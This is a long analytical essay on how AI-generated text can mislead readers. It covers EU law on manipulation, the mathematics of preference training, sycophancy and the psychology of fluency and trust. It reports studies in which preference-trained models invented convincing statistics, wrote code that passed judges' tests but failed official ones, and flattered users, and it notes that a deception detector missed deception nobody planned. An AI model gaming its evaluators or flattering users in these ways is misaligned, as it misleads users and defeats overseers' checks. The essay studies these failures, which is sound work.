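Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques if these have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting how people behave. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

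In the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the word "effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary, while "purposefully" seems to require it. The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat a provider's intent to distort behaviour as a sufficient but not a necessary condition, so the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because such techniques can "game" training on human feedback. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for the first explanation.

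The guidelines give the hypothetical example of a chatbot, offered as a health coach, that exploits users' vulnerabilities and urges them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If someone could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack, the system falls under the prohibition even if the provider never intended any of this. It matters whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it.

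The prohibition is much narrower than the idea of a memetic hazard. It concerns decisions and significant harm, so a false belief about a museum falls outside it. The European Commission also says that models that "hallucinate", or produce false statements nobody intended, may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. In its guidelines, the Commission calls for a narrow reading of the prohibitions because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read "purposefully" differently.

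### How ratings can select a confident falsehood

Raters often compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly use a rule named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.5 gives 62%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

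In an invented example, raters notice some factual errors but miss many, so being true adds only 0.5 to an answer's score, while sounding convincing adds 1. One answer confidently gives 1987 as the year Marley's home became a museum, which is false, and scores 1. Another correctly but hesitantly says it was probably 1986, and scores 0.5. The false answer wins σ(1 − 0.5), or 62%, of the comparisons between them.

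Developers then train the model to produce answers that score well. They usually also penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because a model that chases the score without restraint can end up writing nonsense. In theory, the best trade-off between the two is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model move further. Dividing the formula for the false answer by the formula for the true one gives

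π(false)/π(true) = π₀(false)/π₀(true) · exp((1 − 0.5)/β)

If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, training makes the false one e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the true one. The raters preferred it by only about 1.65 to 1, but training raises those odds to the tenth power (1/β).

Training favours the false answer only because of the assumption that a convincing manner counts for more than truth, and β determines only how strongly. With β = 1, for instance, training would favour the false answer by 1.65 to 1, the same odds as among the raters. If better-informed raters reward truth at 1.5 instead of 0.5, the hesitant answer scores 1.5 and the false one still scores 1, so training with the original β favours the true answer by 148 to 1.

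Only some of the raters need to be well informed. If a quarter of them look up the year and always choose the correct answer, while the rest behave as before, the false answer wins only 47% of the comparisons. A reward model that matches this figure leads to odds of nearly 4 to 1 in favor of the true answer.

The example also leaves out an answer that is both true and confident. If all four combinations are equally likely at first, the original scores give this result:

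| Answer | Score | Before training | After training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and confident | 1.5 | 25% | 99.3% |
| False and confident | 1 | 25% | 0.7% |
| True and hesitant | 0.5 | 25% | 0.005% |
| False and hesitant | 0 | 25% | Almost 0% |

So even these poorly informed raters would produce a truthful model if it could give the right year as easily and confidently as the wrong one. That is plausible for well-known facts, but for obscure ones the model may have no good way of telling 1986 from 1987. Although ratings on other questions can't supply the year of this museum, they can train the model to sound sure, because raters reward a confident manner on every subject. The model can then either guess confidently or admit doubt, and the raters in the example reward the guess.

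Preference training can make answers more truthful. *Artificial Influence* cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a test of how truthfully models answer questions. The score rose from about 29% to 59% after training on human feedback.

### What happened when people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024, on models that are now very old. They recruited 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each person saw the passage, the question and two answers, along with the model's choice and its argument for that choice. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another 10 people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could test it. Participants earned more money for correct judgements. None of them knew whether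 an answer came from the model before or after preference training.

The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, a general one based on ordinary users' preferences and one based on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
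|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. The judges spent as much time as before on the questions and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become lazy.

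After training, the model argued for its wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending another, which revealed the error. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics that the trained model had made up. In the programming task, faulty programs became harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. One program passed all of the judges' tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the judges' tests.

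Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether answers were correct. These models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which supports the assumption in the invented case that the problem comes from what the ratings reward.

The critique in ICLR Blogposts is consistent with this calculation. The reward models could not see the passages, so the truth of an answer could barely affect its score. The model in training saw only shortened passages and usually could not find the correct answer. That left training to select for how answers were written. When the critics put these faults back into their improved set-up, which used a newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but, unlike in the original, did not fall as the reward rose. The programming task had a milder form of the problem. About a third of the task descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length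 may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

The human results seem best read as showing what can happen when training rewards answers that nobody has properly checked. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training has this effect, and the critics think the reported effects are probably much too large.

### Sycophancy and indifference to truth

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Maynard summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A human flatterer usually has a strategy, and listeners can watch for signs of it. Maynard suggests that a model's flattery may lack those signs because it comes from training, and proposes testing this hypothesis by comparing how often people detect flattery from models and from other people.

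In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when those actions involved deception or other harm. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more.

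That last result matters for training because people who are pleased with a misleading answer will rate it highly. Giving them more time may not help if they don't want to find the error. But the 2026 study of three rating collections found only a modest average preference for validating answers, so the pressure towards sycophancy probably varies a lot between data sets.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, from "bullshitters", who don't care either way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, measures this indifference in language models. The researchers estimate the probability a model assigns to a statement being true, record whether the model asserts it, and calculate the correlation between the two. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of this correlation. A model scores close to 1 if its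 claims are unrelated to the probabilities it assigns. It scores close to 0 if it consistently asserts what it rates as likely to be true or, like a consistent liar, what it rates as likely to be false.

Preference training raised the index and made vague, empty or selectively true statements more common in tests, such as those where the model acted as a shopping assistant. The result suggests that training can make models less truthful without making them less informed or giving them an intent to lie. It depends on treating a model's probabilities as its beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

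### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users too much. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and applauding people for stopping their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and said it had not intended these effects.

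In OpenAI's explanation, published in early May, pleasing the user had gained weight relative to everything else, as in the invented case. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the thumbs-up reward, so exactly how much it contributed is unknown.

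The update had done well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. The critics of Wen and colleagues accept that this kind of product failure is real. They distinguish it from training on paid raters' judgements, because users rate answers to their own questions and may reward whatever pleases them.

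### Whose intent is missing?

The claim that nobody intended a text to exploit readers covers the model, the user and the developer, and some of them may have intended it even if others did not.

Whether the model itself has intent depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition that Henry Ashton, a member of their group, modelled on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A model that gets a museum date wrong hardly meets these conditions, since it gains nothing from the reader's mistake. But many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning could be about how to win the user's approval. Intent therefore has to be checked case by case, since neither how a model writes nor how it was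 trained rules it out.

Checking for misleading output is difficult. Wen and colleagues took a method that detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On their own model, which they had not meant to make misleading, the method did little better than guessing. The results don't show what either model intended, but they suggest that a detector tested on deception that researchers trained into a model may miss deception that nobody planned.

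The user is often the person misled. Someone who asks a chatbot when an event happened does not intend to deceive themselves, and if they paste a wrong answer into a newsletter, they mislead its readers without meaning to. A user who requests a fraudulent email does intend to deceive, whether or not the model does.

The developer is the hardest case. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention could be imputed from that of its designers, its users or the product itself, or from its foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects stretches the meaning of "intention". As the article acknowledges, foreseeability of harm is the test for negligence, and someone can be negligent about a result they never wanted.

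Researchers had been warning about sycophancy for years, but before April 2025 a developer could perhaps still say it had not expected users' ratings to cause so much flattery. Developers can hardly say so now, though it is less clear whether knowing about an effect amounts to intending it.

English criminal law allows a jury to find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow and the defendant knew this. Everyday judgements can be stricter, and people seem quite ready to treat indifference to a known harm as intent. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme while saying he does not care at all whether it harms the environment. The programme does harm the environment, and 82% said the chairman had done so intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead,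 only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

With hundreds of millions of users, it is virtually certain that a chatbot will mislead some of them. But car makers also know that some of their customers will die in crashes, and hardly anyone thinks that they intend those deaths. A more useful question is whether the developer would be disappointed if the effect disappeared. Developers would presumably be delighted if their models stopped getting dates wrong. Flattery is less clear-cut, because it may keep people coming back. A developer that discovers this and keeps the flattery *for that reason* is using it as a means, and then does intend it, even if it arose by accident. (So, of course, does one that trains a model to be persuasive in the first place.)

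A developer falls in between if it knows about the flattery, gets no benefit from it and doesn't bother to fix it. It doesn't intend to mislead anyone, but its indifference is close to what Klenk means by manipulation. Lack of intent would not be a defence under the Commission's guidelines either, if the flattery distorted people's decisions and caused significant harm that the developer could have foreseen and prevented.

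## Fluency and other cues of credibility and attention

Training can favour a confident falsehood only because readers respond to confidence. The first two premises of the argument are that readers use cues to judge claims they cannot check, and that these cues are useful evidence about a person but much weaker evidence about a model. Psychologists studied such cues for decades before chatbots existed, so the evidence on how people judge statements in general is much better than the evidence on how they judge a model's statements.

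### Why easy statements seem true

Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a statement. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones more often. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but people seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth.

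Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in. The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate statements as truer when they have met them before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the 1977 experiment in which Lynn Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated it. Students rated lists of 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false statements, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, with increases for both true and false statements, while ratings of the others stayed about the same.

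Few students would have known the facts about divorce, and psychologists long assumed that the effect would disappear when people knew the answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as that a sari is the short, pleated skirt that Scots wear. People rated the statement as truer if they had read it before, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked. They still rejected it, but less firmly.

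Fazio and colleagues also compared two accounts of how people make these judgements. In the first, people search their memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the second, they rely on fluency first and search their memory only when a statement doesn't feel easy to process. The second account fitted the data better. But *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) corrects some technical faults in the first account and reports that the existing data then no longer clearly favour either.

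They then ran two new experiments with 324 people in all. The first included falsehoods that hardly anyone would accept. Repetition still made people more likely to call these true, but by only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. In the second, hints that reminded people of relevant facts made them far more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The memory-first account fitted both experiments better. Knowledge therefore seems to protect people more than the title of the 2015 paper suggests, though not completely.

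*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) is the largest review so far, combining 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimates that repetition raises truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

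The effect varied widely around the average. For news headlines it was only 0.17. It was 0.47 when people had only read or heard the statements the first time, but 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, when they had judged whether each statement was true. A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Someone who glances at a search summary to find out when a museum opened is probably more like the people who only read the statements than those who judged them, and Google's note advising users to double-check resembles the general warning. Ye and colleagues also found that paraphrases worked about as well as exact repetition, which matters because a model rarely words a claim the same way twice.

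These findings support premise 1, but they don't transfer straightforwardly to language models. A model's writing is fluent in that it is grammatical and well organised, while processing fluency is how easily a reader takes something in. The two often go together, but a grammatical paragraph about pension law can still be very hard to read. Most of the experiments also used short trivia statements and made them easier to process by repeating them, and psychologists disagree about why repetition makes statements seem true. A rival explanation, the referential theory, holds that repeating a statement strengthens the connections between related memories, which makes the statement seem true. If that is the main cause, the experiments on repetition are weaker evidence about well-written prose.

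### How people decide whom to believe

People don't believe everything that reads easily. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that vigilance against misinformation must have evolved together with the ability to communicate. They reason that listeners want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to produce some effect on listeners, and a falsehood sometimes does this better. If listeners could not defend themselves, they would lose so much by listening that communication would stop being worthwhile.

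Some philosophers and psychologists hold instead that people believe what they hear by default and become critical only when something prompts them to. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues supported this view with an experiment in which people learned supposed Hopi words. Participants read a sentence such as "A Monishna is a star" and then saw a signal indicating whether it was true or false. When the researchers distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert proposed that people accept a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step.

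Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had a reason to care what a Monishna was, since nothing follows from learning that it is not a star. When other researchers used statements such as "Patrick is a good father", whose falsehood would tell people something, the automatic acceptance disappeared. On this view, vigilance takes effort, and people don't make that effort when a claim doesn't matter to them.

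"Epistemic Vigilance" compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also give some attention to everybody's path, and more when someone behaves oddly. They can trust each other because everyone is watching. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and people need some of it to trust at all.

Electric cars offer an analogy for language models. Pedestrians listen for engines, but an electric car moving slowly makes hardly any noise. The silence isn't meant to deceive anyone, and the pedestrian's hearing is fine, but someone who has learned that silence means an empty road may step out in front of the car. The silence is an honest non-signal in Maynard's sense because it is real but no longer means that the road is empty. The European Union now requires new electric cars to make an artificial sound at low speeds.

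In their account of vigilance, Sperber and colleagues think that dishonesty is a much bigger problem for listeners than incompetence. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so we would usually benefit from relying on their competence, even without much checking. A model's wrong date is much more like incompetence than a lie. If people mainly look out for liars, they may be poorly prepared for a source that makes mistakes without any of the signs of lying.

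Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that people are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. A chatbot does not become more careful because one user doubts its answer. Users' vigilance can affect it only indirectly, for example through ratings, complaints or the developer's fear for its own reputation. The raters in preference training are therefore unusually important, because they stand in for millions of later readers.

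### Four ways past vigilance

People already discount many signals that take little effort to produce. Shoppers ignore the phrase "the best", for example, because anyone can say it about a product. Maynard argues that model text differs because readers can't see how little effort it took. A clear page about kidney disease used to require someone who understood the subject, or who would at least spend an afternoon reading about it, and a model's page looks the same. The model's page also answers the reader's own question, which would have taken a person attention and effort, whereas an advertisement is the same for everybody.

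Maynard proposes four ways such text could get past people's vigilance, one of which is fluency without understanding. People who haven't thought about a complicated subject find it hard to talk about smoothly, so listeners reasonably take smoothness as a sign of thought. But a model can write just as smoothly about subjects where its training text was thin or contradictory.

Models can also show warmth and competence without stakes. A friend who spends an evening helping with a tax form gives up the evening, which shows that they care. A doctor who says "that's outside my specialty" shows some awareness of the limits of their knowledge. A model gives up almost nothing by being patient with everyone, and Maynard thinks it has no built-in way of recognising its limits. That last claim seems too strong, since the probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured helped separate right answers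 from wrong ones.

People may also ask a model to evaluate information for them instead of checking its answers themselves. Someone can ask a chatbot what a study found, then ask it whether the study is any good and whether its source is trustworthy. Maynard mentions a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but concedes that people who dislike critical thinking may use the tools more. Delegating can be sensible, since a current model may well judge a medical trial better than a layperson would. The risk is that people carry the habit over to questions the model handles poorly, and stop practising the judgement they would need to notice this.

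The last route is sycophancy. A sycophantic answer may lack the usual signs of flattery, and it can also get past another defence. People check a new claim against what they already think, and an answer that agrees with them passes automatically. Even a very careful reader who relies on this check would miss the sycophancy.

Maynard expects these effects to be weaker when users have been warned, know the subject well, face an important decision, compare several sources or repeatedly see the model make mistakes. People learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn to judge models' output better too, but they can't learn from the many errors they don't notice.

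Maynard speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable because they use models more, are confident that they would spot a problem, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. A programmer might catch every invented function name and still not notice that the model's suggestions had shaped the whole design. Nobody has tested this properly. Ye and colleagues report that, in research on repetition, cognitive ability makes little difference to how strongly people show the illusory truth effect, which fits neither the idea that clever people are safe nor the idea that they are especially vulnerable.

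### What keeps people reading

Text can only change the beliefs of people who read it, so cues that hold attention matter as well as cues that earn trust, and the same cue often does both.

Length is the best-studied example. A long answer gives readers more to think about and makes it look as if someone took trouble over it, and people treat effort as a sign of quality. In an experiment published in 2004, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues showed people a poem and told some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that it had taken 18. The second group thought the poem was better. A model can produce three careful-looking pages in less time than a person needs to read the first paragraph, so their length is very little evidence of care. Length can also put people off, and readers who give up halfway may miss errors later in the text.

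Personal relevance makes people pay more attention to an answer, but doesn't necessarily make them believe it. A chatbot's answer is usually about something that concerns the user personally, such as their rash, landlord or essay. But the experiments with Monishna and Patrick suggest that relevance also makes people more vigilant. Someone asking about a lump on their neck will probably read the answer more closely, and doubt it more, than someone settling a bet about a museum.

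Response speed is another cue to how sure a speaker is in conversation. Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams reported in 1995 that speakers paused longer before answering general-knowledge questions when they felt less sure, and that people listening to recordings judged an answer less likely to be right after a long pause. Maynard points out that models answer without the delays that go with effortful thought, and that they never seem tired or busy. Designers add hesitations to some voice assistants to make them sound natural, so these don't reflect doubt about the answer.

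This has changed a little since models began to work through problems before answering. These models often take longer on harder questions, so the delay may be a rough sign of difficulty. But readers may misinterpret it. A person who sees that the program "thought" for a minute might reasonably conclude that the question was hard and the answer less certain, or, by the logic of the poem, that the answer must be especially good.

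### An example with numbers

A small calculation shows what goes wrong when readers apply to models a cue they learned from people. Suppose that half of the claims people make about some difficult subject are sound. They express 80% of the sound claims fluently, because they know what they are talking about, but only 40% of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a fluent claim is sound:

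P(sound | fluent) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

The reader is right to raise their confidence from 50% to 67% when a claim is fluent. A halting claim is even more informative, because the same calculation lowers their confidence to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 25%.

Now suppose that a model is also right half the time on this subject but writes fluently in 98% of cases, whether or not the claim is sound:

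P(sound | fluent) = (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) = 0.5

The fluency isn't evidence either way, so the reader should stay at 50%. A reader who goes up to 67% out of habit trusts the model too much.

That conclusion depends on the model being right only half the time. If it answers about 90% of such questions correctly, its fluency is still no evidence that an answer is correct, but the correct figure is now 90%, so the reader at 67% trusts it far too little. A reader who already knows about the 90% and adds the usual boost for fluency arrives at (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 95%, which is only five percentage points too high.

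The next table follows a very simple reader, who accepts every fluent claim and rejects all the others, through 100 claims from each source.

| Source | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, right 50% of the time | 40 | 20 |
| Model, right 50% of the time | 49 | 49 |
| Model, right 90% of the time | 88 | 10 |

This reader ends up with more than twice as many false beliefs when the model is no more accurate than people, but half as many when it is much more accurate, even though the cue no longer indicates accuracy. So the fact that models can easily produce such cues doesn't by itself show that people believe models too much. Whether they do depends on how often the model is right and how much the reader trusted it to begin with.

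A reader can judge a model's average accuracy correctly and still misjudge individual answers. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on well-known topics, which make up five out of six questions, and half the time on obscure ones, so that it is right 90% of the time overall. A reader who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right will be slightly too doubtful about the well-known topics and much too trusting about the obscure ones. With a human guide, a change in tone might have shown the reader which answers were less certain. As models become more accurate, the danger lies less in readers trusting them too much overall and more in readers failing to tell good answers from bad ones.

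### Experiments that vary the style

The obvious test is to keep the content of a model's answer fixed, change only how it is written, and see whether readers' beliefs change. Several experiments come close to doing this.

In one experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had models explain their answers in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave no reasons and had about nine words. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the models' stated confidence and also rose with length.

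The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, but the difference was not reliable. In a related experiment with unmodified explanations, people scored about 59 or 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored between 75 and 78%.

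The experiment is good evidence that length works as a credibility cue, but it doesn't isolate length completely. A longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, and giving reasons some weight is not a mistake in itself. It was also reasonable for people to rely on these models, even though they were too confident in the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

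Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, separated tone from content more carefully. Their 304 participants in the United States judged factual claims and matters of opinion, read an AI answer and then judged them again. A language model wrote a neutral answer, then rewrote it with hedges such as "I'm not sure" or assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly", without changing the substance. A second set of answers contained more facts, statistics and citations.

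Detailed answers in the neutral tone changed people's beliefs most. The very confident tone also moved people towards the AI's position, but it was less effective at getting them to switch sides. Perhaps words like "undoubtedly" remind people of a salesman and make them wary, which would be an example of epistemic vigilance. The neutral tone, which neither hedged nor boasted, was also the model's default. If this result holds more widely, models are more persuasive in their ordinary tone than when they sound especially sure of themselves.

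In this experiment's factual task the AI was always right, although participants didn't know it. Believing it therefore raised their share of correct judgements from 63% to 80%. Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI never erred, these were likely to be people who had resisted it. The experiment can show how tone affects belief, but not how often tone leads people into error. In about a fifth of all cases people moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misread which side it was on.

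*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines repetition in varied wording. The study used posts from two real disinformation campaigns, about the 2020 American election and COVID-19. Some of the 1,200 participants saw the campaigns' identical repeated posts, some saw versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and a control group saw unrelated posts. The campaigns were deliberate, but the comparison is still useful because it changes the wording of a claim and keeps its meaning nearly the same.

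The paraphrases had little effect on belief. Compared with the control group, people who saw them rated the exact false claim 0.13 points higher on a six-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. They did think that more people agreed with the campaign's broader story, but on this measure too, the paraphrases did not differ reliably from the identical posts. In an unplanned analysis, the effect on belief was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. Most participants already rejected the claims, with an average rating of about 2.5, and the illusory truth effect is strongest when people don't know what to think. The experiment gives reason not to assume that people will accept a falsehood just because a model has reworded it.

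Clear prose can also help readers remember facts. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, had people read about historical events such as the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and then answer factual questions. In one experiment with 193 people and another with about 1,900, those who read a summary by ChatGPT remembered more than those who read an expert blog post or a Wikipedia article, whether or not they knew that a model had written it. The researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers in advance so that its summary would cover them, which may have made it more focused on the tested facts than the human texts were. If clarity did help, it would presumably help people remember errors, such as wrong dates, just as well.

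None of these experiments isolates fluency as Reber and Schwarz did with coloured letters. They varied stated confidence, length, detail or wording, or compared whole texts that differed in many ways. Maynard suggests testing fluency by adding hesitations to model text to see whether people believe it less, and by comparing model text with equally fluent human text. For now, the claim that fluency itself makes people believe models rests mostly on older research about short statements. The evidence for length and stated confidence is more direct.

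### Are people hard to persuade?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than is usually thought. He reviews propaganda, advertising and religious missions and finds that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. People compare a claim with what they already believe, ask whether the argument for it is good and consider who is making it. They are especially sceptical of new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from strangers. If he is right, a polished style should do little to make people believe a falsehood, because they weigh its content too.

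Maynard accepts that people's defences generally work, but argues that they work against the kinds of source from which people learned them, and that a model's combination of features may be too unfamiliar to trigger them. Maynard cites a large study of persuasion by chatbots as evidence that models are different, but concedes that it measured short-term changes of attitude and did not examine vigilance. Maynard also writes that direct tests "remain to be conducted". The argument therefore gives a reason why Mercier's evidence might not apply to models, but doesn't show that this is the case.

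*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true or false claims. The models had less success in arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth, but true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. Mercier's account fits the confident people well. The people who were unsure had little to compare the claims with, and the quality of the arguments did not make up for that.

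Truth also seemed to help human persuaders more than models. In the one experiment that compared them, people had a significant advantage when arguing for a true claim rather than a false one, but models did not. One possible explanation is that skilled debaters depend less on having the facts on their side. If so, readers who weigh content could still be misled, because a good enough writer can make a convincing case for either side.

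The same experiments included bare hints, which gave people an answer without any discussion. After a hint, people were as likely to switch from a true claim to a false one as the reverse. Knowing the truth protected them only in conversations, perhaps because these gave them arguments to find fault with.

Mercier's objection is therefore strongest against the fear that models will talk people out of things they know or care about. It is much weaker for the museum date. Propaganda fails because it tries to change beliefs that people already hold, but someone who asks when Bob Marley's home became a museum usually has no prior belief about the date. The answer contradicts nothing they know and comes without an argument they could examine for flaws. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and many of those questions are like this one.

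## Whether an apparent lack of motive disarms readers

People doubt a car dealer's praise for a car because they know the dealer wants to sell it. They discount what politicians say about the economy just before an election for much the same reason. A chatbot seems to have no motive, so its errors, such as a wrong date for a museum, may not arouse this suspicion at all.

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people defend themselves against advertising and selling. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. People build it over a lifetime from experience, watching others and the culture around them. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of the model, mentions its "change-of-meaning principle", which holds that an action means something different to people once they recognise it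 as a tactic. A customer may be pleased when a shop assistant says that a jacket suits them. If the assistant then says the same to the next three people, the compliment looks like a sales technique, and the customer may also start to question any discount on offer.

Maynard gives three reasons why a chatbot may not activate what users know about persuasion. Users think of the conversation as help, not persuasion. The program has no visible interest in whether they believe it, although the company that runs it may. The goals and tactics that people have learned to look for may also be missing. Maynard suggests that if nothing about the chatbot prompts doubt, people may provisionally accept what it writes.

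But interests can also be a reason to trust someone. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) points out that a person who speaks confidently risks their reputation, which suffers over time if the confidence turns out to be unjustified. A plumber who depends on recommendations has a motive to get the diagnosis right. A reader who notices only that a program without interests gains nothing by misleading people will trust it too much, because the program also loses nothing by being wrong.

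### What an "AI-generated" label tells people

Readers can know that a machine wrote a text without knowing whether somebody wants it to persuade them, and vice versa. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsors, but it does not cover chatbots.

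If machines seem disinterested, learning that a machine wrote something could make people less guarded. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) found signs of this in four experiments with about 2,100 people. Participants in each experiment read the same message arguing against their own view on a subject such as universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Some believed that an AI model had written it, and others that it came from people. Participants thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. Ratings of persuasive intent were 5.17 for ChatGPT and 5.59 for a fellow participant in one experiment, and 5.26 for ChatGPT and 6.54 for a human expert in another.

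People were also more receptive to a message about vaccination, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI model rather than a social media influencer. After a message about gun control, those who attributed it to an AI model felt slightly warmer towards the other side than those who attributed it to an advocacy group. Zakary Tormala, a marketing professor at Stanford, says in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) that people believe AI "has no persuasive intent" and "is not inherently biased". He also warns that the experiments did not address whether the information was accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

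Readers easily suspect influencers and advocacy groups, so these two comparisons may reflect distrust of those sources as much as trust in machines. Readers may also be receptive to a view without adopting it, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

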